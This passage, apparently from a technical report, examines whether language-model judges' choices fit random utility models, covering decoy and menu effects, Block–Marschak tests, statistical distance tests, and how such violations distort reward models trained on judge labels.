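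This design is also more sensitive. If each decoy raises its target's share by 5 points, the sum is 1.10. That is twice as far from the limit as either share alone, so the tester needs only about a quarter as many answers per menu.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

The experiment by Buchanan and Foster comes close to a regularity test. The models chose between two investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. They then chose again with a third portfolio added, which had a lower return and a higher risk than both others. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning.

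Buchanan and Foster measured the change D in the log-odds between the two original portfolios and converted it into an index,

2 / (1 + exp(|D|)).

An index of 1 means the odds did not change, and an index of 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. The table gives each model's average index and the change in odds that would produce it in a single comparison. The last column shows how evenly the model divided its choices between two identical portfolios, from 0 if it always picked the same label to 1 for an even split.

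| Model | Average IIA index | Equivalent change in odds | Evenness on identical portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | × 15 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | × 5.6 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | × 5.2 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | × 5.1 | 0.797 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.498 | × 3.0 | 0.072 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.503 | × 3.0 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | × 2.4 | 0.008 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | × 2.1 | 0.014 |
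| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | × 1.6 | 0.269 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | × 1.5 | 0.000 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | × 1.4 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | × 1.2 | 0.836 |

Buchanan and Foster say that the random utility model implies IIA, but only the logit version does. A low index therefore rules out Bradley–Terry and its extension to larger menus, but other random utility models could still fit.

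Many of the models probably broke regularity as well. When one of two portfolios was better on both return and risk, the log-odds in its favour averaged 6.1 across the seven open-weight models, which is odds of about 450 to 1. A third portfolio worse than both others should therefore take a tiny share, far below the thresholds in the table of odds.

The case is strongest for Gemma 4. Its average index of 0.122 is possible only if the odds changed more than threefold in at least three quarters of its comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose choices were much less decisive, the third portfolio may have taken enough share that neither original portfolio's share rose. The index leaves out the third portfolio's share, so it cannot establish whether either original share rose for any model.

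Sampling error lowers some of the scores. The index ignores the direction of a change, so random errors do not cancel. For an evenly matched pair with 50 answers on each menu, they would lower the expected index to about 0.85 even if the odds never changed. This affects the OpenAI and Anthropic models, for which Buchanan and Foster had only sampled answers. The highest and lowest scores both belong to open-weight models with exact probabilities, so sampling error does not explain the wide range.

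The index also depends on how strong a model's preferences are. If a model's logits are all twice as large, the same relative change in its preferences produces twice the change in log-odds. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow the same preferences at strengths of 1, 2 and 4, and the index was 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50 respectively. A model with a high score may therefore simply have weak preferences.

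It is less clear that position bias explains the results. Buchanan and Foster suggest that position bias and IIA violations are closely related, citing Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B, which almost always picked the same label for identical portfolios and also had low IIA scores. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite favored one label just as strongly and scored 0.802, while Gemma 2 chose fairly evenly between labels and scored 0.327. Across all twelve models, the correlation between the two measures is only about 0.24.

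The slot confound is also less of a concern here because Buchanan and Foster corrected for position using log-odds rather than choice probabilities. If a slot adds a constant to a label's logit, averaging the log-odds over all orders cancels the slot's effect exactly, for both pairs and triples.

Fine-tuning lowered or raised the index, depending on the training objective. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen attitude to risk, an early objective lowered its index from 0.920 to 0.587 for one target and 0.355 for another. Adding penalties for label preferences and for changes in the odds between menus brought the two models to 0.800 and 0.948. Menu dependence therefore comes partly from training, at least for one small model choosing portfolios.

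### An irrelevant label that changes the choice

Rajput and colleagues provide clearer evidence against regularity from the typed decision model Jev. They preregistered their predictions and compared menus of two classification labels with menus that also contained a third.

They separated real changes from noise by measuring every menu twice. They then subtracted the average squared difference between repeats from the squared change in log-odds between the two menus. If the errors are independent, the expected value of this estimate is the square of the true change. In simulated data with no effect, the estimate averaged zero, whereas subtracting the size of the noise from the size of the change gave a positive result.

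One of the added labels, a news topic unrelated to the customer's message, received at most 0.1% of the probability. It still shifted the log-odds between the other two labels by 0.20 to 0.23 (root mean square across messages).

A shift of 0.2 moves an even split to about 55 and 45. Because the third label receives only 0.1 points, one of the original labels must gain nearly 5. Jev therefore violated regularity on some messages, in at least one of the two orders of the original labels.

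Rounding does not explain the result. Jev reports probabilities in steps of 0.01, so a small change near zero can look large in log-odds. But the shift was at least as large when Rajput and colleagues kept only messages on which the wrong label had a probability of 0.10 or more. Option order is also an unlikely explanation, because the third label came last throughout this comparison and Jev showed almost no preference for the first option in its average probabilities.

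The violations mostly disappear when the results are pooled across messages. The unrelated label moved the log-odds towards the correct answer by only 0.05 on average, because it shifted them in opposite directions on different messages and these changes largely cancelled.

Rajput and colleagues also tested for attraction by adding a label that resembled the wrong answer. Attraction would have helped the wrong answer, but the log-odds moved towards the correct one by 0.10 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.12), which matches a similarity effect. The shift grew to 0.18 when the added label came first. A label that resembled the correct answer had no detectable effect.

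The same experiment on a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, produced shifts of 0.70 to 1.10. This model had no run-to-run noise, and its probabilities were the ones it assigned directly to the option names listed in its prompt.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about how important family is. A model might give "very important" a probability of 75% when "not at all important" is not an option and 84% when it is, even though the added option gets very little probability. Taken at face value, this 9-point rise violates regularity. However, the figures are illustrative and come without an estimate of noise. Adding an endpoint to a rating scale may also change what the other answers mean, so the example is weaker evidence about choices between separate responses.

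### Decoys in hiring, shopping and medical information

Most decoy experiments on language models tested models that newer ones have replaced. They show that decoy effects can occur, but provide little evidence of how large these effects are in current judges.

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, directly tested regularity in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models chose between two candidates for each of six jobs, then chose again with a decoy added as a third candidate. In one example, a hospital is hiring a nurse and considers clinical decision-making and patient care equally important. The target has 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, the competitor has 6 and 3, and the decoy has 2 and 5. The decoy is worse than the target on both counts but beats the competitor on patient care.

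The target's share rose for every job with both models, except for mechanical engineers with GPT-4. In that case, a decoy with the same degree as the target did raise the target's share. Each GPT-4 result on a three-candidate menu came from 600 answers, 100 in each of the six orders.

Valkanova and Yordanov averaged the choice probabilities over all orders, and the models had a strong order bias, so a slot preference could have produced some of these rises. But other results count against that explanation. When the decoy was worse than the competitor instead of the target, the effect reversed. Candidates who were worse than both the target and the competitor had little influence.

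A slot bonus would push the target's share in the same direction in all three cases. The two-decoy test is designed to detect the reversal. Each decoy helps the candidate it resembles, so if the decoys themselves attract few choices, the two candidates' shares, each measured with its own decoy present, add up to more than 1. The study is therefore good evidence that both models violated random utility in this task.

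With GPT-3.5, the decoy raised the target's share only when decoy and target had the same gender, even though gender was irrelevant to the choice. A prompt that explained the decoy effect and advised against it did not reliably reduce it in either model. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. The target's share rose when the third candidate had 1 year of one qualification and 8 of the other, which made the target the most balanced of the three.

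*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested decoys on products such as phones, cars and frying pans. The researchers subtracted the target's share without the decoy from its share with it, which is the right comparison for regularity. Models trained to follow instructions generally showed a stronger decoy effect than their untuned versions. The researchers used every order of the options, so a slot preference could contribute here too. Comparing results for cheaper and more expensive targets would help rule it out. The printed example prompt mentions three phone brands even when it lists only two, which keeps the instructions constant but makes them wrong for the smaller menu.

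In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) found that several GPT models showed all four effects in the table above. The models' suggestions and lists of pros and cons also depended on the context, which suggests that the effects are not limited to forced choices. The result is qualitative, so it doesn't show how much any option's share rose.

*The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) reports an experiment closer to what AI judges do, because the models assessed written texts. Nine models rated the credibility of three articles about a COVID-19 treatment on a five-point scale. One article, the target, contained misinformation, and another was correct. The third was either a random article or a decoy with more obvious misinformation. GPT-4o rated the target article on blood-pressure drugs 3.02 on average when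 the third article was random and 3.51 when it was the decoy.

The results varied between models and topics. In the published table, the target's rating rose significantly in 13 of 24 comparisons and fell significantly in three. In two more, the averages and the test statistic point in opposite directions. These counts exclude Claude 3 Haiku, whose target ratings in the table are identical to Llama 3 70B's.

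These results show that a model's rating of one text can depend on the texts beside it. They don't show a violation of regularity, because the decoy replaced another article, so neither menu was a subset of the other. Ratings also don't have to add up to 1, so one article's rating can rise without another's falling.

### Tests on judges of AI responses

Few studies have tested decoys on judges of AI responses. None of the experiments above adds a degraded copy of one AI response to a pair and compares the judge's choices before and after. The two closest studies start with three responses and replace the third.

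Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 judges rank responses A, B and C, and then A, B and D. They counted how often the order of A and B reversed.

| Judge | Reversals, third response last | Reversals, third response first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

For rankings, random utility makes a simpler prediction than regularity. If the judge draws each ranking from a fixed mixture and reports it in full, it must place A above B equally often whichever third response is present. Testing this requires repeated rankings of the same menu. Tripathi and colleagues compared single rankings and did not report how often the order reversed when the menu stayed the same, so noise could account for much of the result. A judge that always had a 94% chance of placing A above B would reverse their order between two rankings about 11% of the time, even if the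 menu had no effect.

The rates were higher when the third response came first, which suggests that its placement matters, as it did for Jev. That comparison kept A and B in the same order, but it also moved both down one slot.

If the judges had only picked a winner, even a reliable reversal would have been compatible with random utility. Suppose a judge picks A and B half the time each. Adding a near-copy of A as the third response can leave A with 25% and B with 50%, and adding a near-copy of B instead can do the opposite. The order of A and B reverses between the two cases, but neither is picked more often than when the judge chose between A and B alone.

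The near-copy experiment by Bakshi and colleagues controlled better for slot effects. The near-copy and the unrelated response that replaced it appeared in the same slots, so a general preference for certain slots has little effect on the comparison. Within single prompts, the similarity effect was clear for only two of the four judges.

That experiment's data could pass a regularity test almost whatever the judges did. A near-copy is usually about as good as the response it resembles, so it takes a large share of the choices. If three responses get about a third each, the sum in the two-decoy test is roughly 0.67, and a judge would need a menu effect of more than 30 points to push it above 1. To catch smaller violations, a test needs a third response that the judge almost never picks, such as the bread answer with its missing step.

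## Testing many menus at once with the Block–Marschak conditions

A judge's choices can satisfy regularity and the triangle inequality everywhere even when no fixed mixture of rankings could produce them. The Block–Marschak conditions rule this out by combining the choice probabilities from every possible menu.

### The conditions and their meaning

Let X be the full set of responses, and let A be a menu that contains response x. Define

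q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^(|B|−|A|) p(x, B),

where the sum runs over every menu B that contains A, including A itself, and |B| is the number of responses in B. The sum starts with x's share on A, subtracts its share on each menu with one extra response, adds back its share on each menu with two extra responses, and so on up to X. The Block–Marschak conditions require q(x, A) to be at least zero for every x and A.

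If the judge draws its rankings from a fixed mixture, q(x, A) is the probability that x ranks above everything else in A and below everything outside A.

1. p(x, A) is the total weight of the rankings that put x first in A.
2. In some of these rankings, x also beats a response y outside A. Subtracting p(x, A ∪ {y}) for each such y removes them.
3. This removes a ranking twice if x beats two outside responses, so the sum adds back the menus with two extra responses, and further terms correct for larger numbers. Only the rankings in which x beats nothing outside A remain.

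In the bread example, q(x, {x}) = 1 − 0.55 − 0.65 + 0.40 = 0.20. This matches the combined weight of the two rankings that put x last.

A probability cannot be negative, so every random utility model satisfies the conditions. Block and Marschak proved this half of the result in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959). In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the other half, that a mixture of rankings exists whenever the conditions hold and the tester knows the choice probabilities on all menus. Colonius explains that constructing the mixture is an important part of Falmagne's proof. One way to construct it is to draw each ranking from the top down.

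1. Draw the first response from X with probabilities q(x, X), which are just the choice probabilities on the full menu.
2. Remove that response and call the remaining menu A. Draw the next response y from A with probability proportional to q(y, A).
3. Repeat until one response is left.

In the bread example, x comes first with probability 0.40. On the remaining menu, q(y, {y, z}) = 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 and q(z, {y, z}) = 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, so when x comes first, y comes second three times in four. The ranking x, y, z therefore has a weight of 0.30 and x, z, y has a weight of 0.10, as in the original table. A negative q would require a negative probability in step 2.

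*An Alternative Approach for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Turansick, 2023) notes that with four or more responses, different mixtures of rankings can produce the same choice probabilities. Passing the test therefore does not reveal which rankings the judge uses. Asking the judge for full rankings would help, because *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) states that q is also the relevant probability for ranking data. A tester could count how often x takes the position that q describes in the judge's stated rankings, and compare that frequency with the q computed from its choices.

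### Three responses: regularity is enough

With three responses there are 12 conditions, four for each response. Those for x are as follows.

- On the full menu, q(x, X) = p(x, X), which is never negative.
- On a pair, q(x, {x, y}) = p(x, {x, y}) − p(x, X). This is at least zero exactly when adding z does not raise x's share. The pair {x, z} works the same way.
- On its own, q(x, {x}) = 1 − p(x, {x, y}) − p(x, {x, z}) + p(x, X). Because the shares on each menu add up to 1, this equals [p(y, {x, y}) − p(y, X)] + [p(z, {x, z}) − p(z, X)], and regularity makes both brackets non-negative.

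Regularity is therefore a complete test for three responses. *An Axiomatization of Stochastic Utility* (Li, 2021) uses the same simplification in a model of choices made over two periods.

Once the tester has shares for the full menu of x, y and z, the triangle inequality adds nothing to regularity. By regularity, y's share against x, z's share against y and x's share against z are each at least as large as the same response's share on the full menu. The three full-menu shares add up to 1, so these pairwise shares add up to at least 1. The opposite shares, for x over y, y over z and z over x, therefore add up to at most 2, as the triangle inequality requires.

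### Four responses: regularity can hold while the conditions fail

For larger sets, regularity is only the first group of Block–Marschak conditions, according to *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020). The judge below satisfies that group but fails a later one.

| Menu | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – |
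| a, c | 0.60 | – | 0.40 | – |
| a, d | 0.60 | – | – | 0.40 |
| b, c | – | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| b, d | – | 0.60 | – | 0.40 |
| c, d | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a, b, c | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | – |
| a, b, d | 0.45 | 0.30 | – | 0.25 |
| a, c, d | 0.50 | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| b, c, d | – | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a, b, c, d | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

No response ever gains share when the menu grows, so regularity holds throughout. Any three of the responses, tested without the fourth, fit a mixture of rankings. But the condition for a on the menu {a, b} fails:

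q(a, {a, b}) = 0.50 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.30 = −0.10.

Adding c to the pair lowers the probability of choosing a by 5 percentage points, and so does adding d. Adding both lowers it by 20. As in the highlighted-products example, the drop from adding both rivals cannot exceed the sum of the separate drops under a mixture. That sum is 10 points here, so the probability of choosing a would be at least 0.40. The conditions for a on {a, c} and {a, d} also fail, at −0.05 each, and the other 29 hold.

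An AI judge might behave like this if a were a long answer and c and d were short ones. One short alternative might barely affect the judge's preference for detail, while two might make the long answer look excessive.

*A Nonparametric Approach with Marginals for Modeling Consumer Choice* (2022) gives an example with the same structure. An option's share is 0.25 when it is offered in a pair, 0.20 when either of two other options is added, and 0.10 when both are added, so q is −0.05. The paper studies a different family of choice models, which can reproduce these choices.

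### When some menus are missing

Ten responses form 1,013 menus of two or more, so a tester will often have data for only some of them. But computing q(x, A) requires data for every menu that contains A. Turansick points out that if the data cover only pairs, requiring q to be non-negative rules out nothing, even though the triangle inequality still applies.

When some choice probabilities are missing, the tester can treat them as unknowns and look for values that satisfy all the conditions. If such values exist, the data fit a mixture of rankings. Suppose the tester in the four-response example never showed the full menu. Shares of 0.40 for a and 0.20 each for b, c and d on that menu satisfy all 32 conditions, so the other ten menus fit random utility. Given those ten menus, random utility also requires a's share on the full menu to lie between 0.40 and 0.45, which the tester can check by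 showing that menu. For the judge in the table, a's share is 0.30, below that range.

Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023), in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives*, study data in which the shares of certain options are always missing. They prove that for such data to fit random utility, every q that the analyst can calculate must be non-negative, and so must some sums and differences of the q values. Researchers often combine the unrecorded options into one "outside option", which ignores the restrictions on sums and differences. A leaderboard that logged wins for some systems and recorded the rest as "other" would lose information in the same way.

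McFadden and Richter found a condition that applies to any collection of menus, and *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) proves it in one paragraph. The condition covers every list of choices such as "x from {x, y}", with repeats allowed. The probabilities of the choices on a list cannot sum to more than the largest number of them that a single ranking would make. The list "x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, z from {z, x}" gives the triangle inequality, because a single ranking makes at most two of these choices. The two-decoy test uses the list "y from {x, y, z₁}, x from {x, y, z₂}", whose probabilities can sum to at most one because no ranking makes both choices. There are infinitely many such lists, and many are redundant, so testers usually have a computer search for a mixture of rankings instead.

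### A small test with five options

*Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, from the choice-consistency software package PrefGraph, is an early example of such a search with a language model. The test asked GPT-4o-mini to choose among five actions in workplace tasks, such as screening a job applicant or routing a support ticket. It used five tasks with ten cases each, and five versions of the instructions. For each combination, the model saw all ten pairs of actions but only five of the ten triples, and no larger menus. It answered 20 times per menu at temperature 0.7. PrefGraph tests random utility with a linear program that searches for weights on all 120 rankings of the five actions.

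In the published table, an average of 74% of combinations passed for security alerts, 62% for job applications, 60% for content moderation and 54% for support tickets. The fifth task, procurement, has incomplete data.

The pass rates in the written findings differ from those in the tables. The text reports 78% for job applications, 90% for alerts and 47% for the clearest content moderation cases, where the table has 13%. The two tables of random utility results, by instruction and by difficulty, are consistent with each other. The figures in the text probably come from another test, since the one for alerts is described as a check for contradictions in a single ranking. The tables are therefore the better guide to random utility.

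Even the tables are hard to interpret, because with 20 answers per menu, a judge that fits random utility perfectly can fail the test by chance. Suppose a judge picks x 95% of the time and y 5% of the time, whether or not a third option z is on the menu. If we sample 20 answers from each menu, x's share will differ between the two samples about 69% of the time. Whenever it differs, either x or y has a larger share on the larger menu, which random utility rules out, so a linear program applied directly to the observed frequencies finds a violation.

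Chance is less likely to explain many of GPT-4o-mini's failures, because only 8% to 12% of menus produced mixed answers. If all 20 answers favour one action in a pair, and all 20 favour the other once a third action is added, sampling error is very unlikely to be the cause. A separate run at temperature zero, with one answer per menu, found 37 reversals across 1,250 three-option menus. In one, the model chose a phone interview over putting an applicant on hold, but chose the hold when automatic rejection was also available. This compromise effect breaks regularity if the answers are stable. PrefGraph's description does not mention randomising the order of the actions, so position could also have contributed.

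### Distance and sampling error

A better test measures how far the choices are from random utility and asks whether sampling error could explain the gap. The choice probabilities that fit some mixture of rankings form a polytope, as they do for pairs. The distance from a judge to this polytope is

d = min √( Σ (p̂(x, A) − p(x, A))² ),

where p̂ are the observed shares, the sum covers every response on every menu shown, and the minimum is over all mixtures of rankings.

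If a judge picks x over y, y over z and z over x, each 80% of the time, the nearest mixture of rankings gives each of these choices a probability of two thirds. The judge's six probabilities on the three pairs each differ from the mixture's by 0.133, so the distance is √(6 × 0.133²) = 0.33.

Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye built a statistical test on this idea in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016). *Column Generation Algorithms for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2018) defines their statistic as the squared distance multiplied by the number of observations. It equals zero exactly when the observed shares fit a random utility model.

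Sampling error can put the observed shares outside the polytope even when the true shares lie inside it or on its edge, so the tester needs a p-value. The bootstrap estimates this error by resampling the judge's answers. The numerical delta method is one version of the bootstrap.

1. Compute the distance d(p̂) for the observed shares.
2. Resample the answers on every menu to get new shares p̂*, and let Z = √n (p̂* − p̂), where n is the sample size.
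3. Add a small multiple of this error to the observed shares, and compute D = [d(p̂ + εZ) − d(p̂)] / ε, with ε = n^(−1/3). This estimates how much sampling error can raise the distance, on a scale multiplied by √n.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which D is at least √n · d(p̂).

A small p-value means that sampling error would rarely produce a distance this large. Tests of this kind need many answers. In simulations of shoppers choosing what to buy within a budget, Kitamura and Stoye's test rejected one inconsistent pattern of choices 33% of the time with 100 observations per budget and 98% of the time with 1,000.

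### Why computation was the obstacle

Finding the nearest mixture is easy with five responses and very hard with 18, because the number of rankings grows so quickly.

| Responses | Rankings | Block–Marschak conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 32 |
| 5 | 120 | 80 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 5,120 |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 245,760 |
| 18 | 6.4 quadrillion | 2,359,296 |

Earlier programs worked with the rankings, and the simplest listed them all. A faster method, column generation, starts with a few rankings, finds the mixture of them that best fits the data, and then searches for another ranking that would improve the fit. It repeats this until no ranking helps. But the search is NP-hard in general, and a bootstrap repeats the whole calculation thousands of times.

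Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, use the Block–Marschak conditions to test data with many menus without listing rankings. Their program treats the probabilities on missing menus as unknowns. The conditions have a repeating structure, so the program can run efficiently on a graphics processor without storing the full table of coefficients. Memory is now the main limit, at about 24 options on their machine.

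They also developed a method for data with few menus, and tested it on people's choices from 301 menus drawn from 25 options. The full test took 25 minutes, compared with 57 hours for the best earlier method, and did not reject random utility (p = 0.14). But the evidence against random utility seemed stronger with more options, since the median p-value was 0.42 when they repeated the test on random subsets of 13 options. Testing many menus together may reveal violations that are too weak to detect in a few.

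### Two models choosing among 18 watches

Chang and colleagues then tested two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on choices among 18 Apple Watches. Each option was a line of text giving the watch's model, size, colour, band and price. They told each language model that it was spending its own money, had to buy exactly one watch, and should reply only with the number of its choice. The prompt also ruled out ties and refusals.

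The 8,807 menus included all 153 pairs, all 816 triples and a random 3% of the menus of each larger size. Each model answered 2,000 times per menu, or about 17.6 million times in total, with the watches in a new random order each time. The bootstrap used 10,000 resamples.

| Model | Distance | 95% interval | p-value | Equivalent shift on every menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.39 | 11.94 to 14.84 | below 0.001 | 10 percentage points |
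| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.22 | 5.45 to 8.99 | below 0.001 | 5 percentage points |

Both models' choices are inconsistent with random utility. The complete test took about two minutes per model, whereas the earlier methods had not finished after 24 hours.

The last column converts each distance into the share that would have to move from one watch to another on every menu to produce it. For example, moving 10 percentage points on each of the 8,807 menus would produce a distance of about 13.3. The actual misfit may be larger on some menus and absent on others.

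Sampling error cannot explain distances this large. The half-width of each interval is the most that resampling moved the whole set of shares in 95% of draws. It is 1.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.8 for DeepSeek, far less than the distances.

The intervals do not overlap, so DeepSeek's choices were closer to random utility. Because each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true distance, Chang and colleagues report the difference as significant at the 10% level.

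However, a judge can have a smaller distance because it answers more randomly, rather than because its preferences are steadier. A judge that picks at random fits a random utility model, since it could be drawing all rankings with equal probability. Because the polytope is convex, replacing half of any judge's answers with random picks cuts its distance at least in half. DeepSeek seems to have answered more randomly. On a menu with n answers, the expected squared sampling error is the chance that two answers differ, divided by n. The intervals imply that two answers to the same menu differed about 70% of the time for DeepSeek and a little under half the time for GPT-6 Luna. Some of DeepSeek's advantage may therefore be noise, which would fit the finding by Song and colleagues that models passed more tests at higher temperatures.

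### Applying the result to AI judges

The watch experiment is the broadest test of random utility in language models described here, but its options were products. A watch has a price and can be described in one line, while an AI judge may have to read several pages per response. The prompt also asked for a personal preference, whereas a judge usually has instructions about what makes a response good.

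About two thirds of the menus listed between 7 and 11 watches, and only 11% were pairs or triples. The distance adds up the misfit across all menus, so it mostly describes choices from long lists. A judge that compares two or three responses at a time could be much closer to random utility.

Position bias could still be a cause even though the order was random. Favouring certain positions can make choices violate random utility even after averaging over orders, and a list of ten watches has more positions than a pair. To check, one could estimate a fixed value for each watch and a bonus for each position, simulate answers to the same 8,807 menus, and compute the distance for the simulated choices. If the distance were near 13 for GPT-6 Luna, position bias could account for the result.

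The distance also does not identify which condition failed. The same distance can result from a decoy that raises its target's share or from two rivals that together take too much from a third option. The tester cannot look up the negative q values either, because most of them depend on menus outside the 3% sample. Comparing observed and fitted shares on each menu would show where the misfit is greatest, but not its cause.

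The pairs and triples include every menu of up to three watches, and for three options regularity is a complete test of random utility. Each triple contains three pairs, and neither watch in a pair should gain share when the third is added, which makes 4,896 comparisons. With 2,000 answers per menu and shares near one half, a rise of about 4.4 percentage points can be detected reliably in a single comparison, before any correction for the number of comparisons. A rise that held up would show which watch gained and which addition caused it.

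A test on AI responses could be much smaller. Five responses to one prompt form 26 menus of two or more, so 2,000 answers per menu would take 52,000 short calls. With no menus missing, the tester could calculate all 80 values of q directly. The value for a response on a pair combines eight choice probabilities and has a standard error of at most about 0.03, so a true value of −0.10, like the one in the table of four responses, would be at least three standard errors below zero.

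## What the violations do to a training signal

A reward model that scores each response separately satisfies random utility, whatever labels it learns from. If the judge that produced those labels violates random utility, the violation becomes error in the scores, and the policy then learns from those scores.

### From verdict to policy update

Training on a judge's choices usually takes four steps.

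1. The judge picks a response w from a menu. This choice is the label.
2. The developer adjusts the reward model to lower a loss. For w and a losing response l, the Bradley–Terry loss is −ln σ(s(w) − s(l)), where s is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). For a larger menu, the ranked-choice loss for a single winner is −ln [e^(s(w)) / Σ e^(s(y))], where the sum covers every response on the menu.
3. The reward model scores new responses from the policy, which is the system in training.
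4. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards high scores, with a penalty β for straying from its starting point. The ideal result gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(s(y)/β), where π₀ is the starting policy.

With many labels for one pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the judge's choice frequency. The fitted gap s(x) − s(y) is then the log-odds of that frequency. In step 4, a gap of g multiplies the policy's odds of writing x rather than y by e^(g/β).

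Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the same loss to the policy's own probabilities. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proves that both methods have the same optimal policy whenever the reward loss has a minimum, so errors in the labels affect both.

### Why a scalar score cannot store a violation

A reward model scores each option separately from the rest of the menu. Choice probabilities computed from its scores with the formula in step 2 therefore always satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and hence regularity. Always picking the highest score also satisfies both, because it amounts to following a single ranking.

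A tester who examined only the reward model would find no violation, even if its labels came from a judge with strong decoy effects. Minimizing the loss gives the scores that best fit the labels overall, and the part of the labels that no scores can fit remains as error.

A more flexible choice model does not necessarily help. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) trains policies on choices from larger menus, using either the logit model or a Mallows model, which draws rankings scattered around a central one. Both models are mixtures of rankings, so they obey regularity. The framework also assumes "reward sufficiency", meaning that the menu affects choices only through the scores of the responses on it. Two decoys with the same score must therefore have the same effect, but a flawed copy of x and a flawed copy of y can have opposite effects even if they are equally bad.

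### An order effect in the labels

Suppose x is better than y by a true log-odds gap of 1, and the judge has an order term of 2 in favour of the first slot. It picks x with probability σ(1 + 2) = 0.95 when x comes first and σ(1 − 2) = 0.27 when x comes second. If half the labels come from each order, x wins 61% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of ln(0.61/0.39) = 0.45.

The table repeats the calculation for other gaps. The last column gives the share of labels someone would have to flip at random, with no order effect, to get the same average.

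| True gap | x wins when first | x wins when second | Average | Fitted gap | Equivalent random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 18% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 2.74 | 4% |

Averaging over both orders shrinks the gap but never changes its sign. For a true gap θ and order term γ, the average exceeds one half exactly when σ(θ + γ) > 1 − σ(θ − γ). The right-hand side equals σ(γ − θ), so the condition reduces to θ > 0.

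Shrinkage alone does limited damage. With β = 0.1, a gap of 1 would multiply the policy's odds of x against y by about 22,000, and a gap of 0.45 multiplies them by about 90, but a developer can offset much of this difference by lowering β. Best-of-N selection depends only on which score is highest, so shrinking every gap without reordering the responses would not affect it.

A fixed order is more dangerous because it can push the policy towards the worse response. The fitted gap is 3 if x always comes first but −1 if x always comes second. The sign reverses whenever the better response is in the unfavoured slot and the order term is larger than the true gap.

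Real labels can change this much. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), AI labels agreed with human ones 63.0% of the time when the response people preferred came first, and 69.3% when it came second. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reordering the responses in one benchmark lowered the accuracy of RRM-7B, a reward model that compares pairs, from 75.8% to 29.6%, well below chance.

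A fixed order also creates errors that generalise. Suppose a judge favours whichever response comes first, and a developer always lists the new system's response before the old system's. The reward model's input doesn't include the order, so training links the judge's bias to whatever distinguishes the new system's writing, such as length or headings. The model will then give higher scores to those features in responses that no judge has compared.

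Even averaging over both orders guarantees the correct sign only for pairs that the judge compares directly. Suppose x is better than z by 1, with an order term of 2, and y is better than z by 0.5, with no order effect. After averaging, the fitted gaps are 0.45 and 0.50, so y scores higher than x although x is truly better by 0.5. This reversal requires the order term to differ between pairs, as it did between tasks in the swap tests above.

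### A menu effect in the labels

In the bread example, the judge picks the thorough answer y 45% of the time against the brief answer x. Suppose adding a third response z, a flawed copy of y, raises y's share to 60%.

| Menu | Share of y | Share of x | Share of z | Fitted gap, s(y) − s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | 0.45 | 0.55 | – | −0.20 |
| {x, y, z} | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | +0.54 |

The same judge produces opposite training signals for the same two answers, depending on whether it sees them as a pair or in a triple with a third. With β = 0.1, training on labels from the pair lowers the policy's odds of y against x by a factor of about 7, and training on labels from the triple raises them by a factor of about 220.

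A reward model trained on the triple predicts that y would beat x 63% of the time if only those two were compared. The judge picks y 45% of the time in that comparison, but the reward model can't represent the difference because it has a single score for y.

Mixing the two kinds of menu gives a fitted gap between those of the separate menus, and its value depends on the share of questions that include the decoy z. The gap is +0.15 when half the questions include z and zero when two sevenths (about 29%) do, so this share determines which answer the policy learns to prefer.

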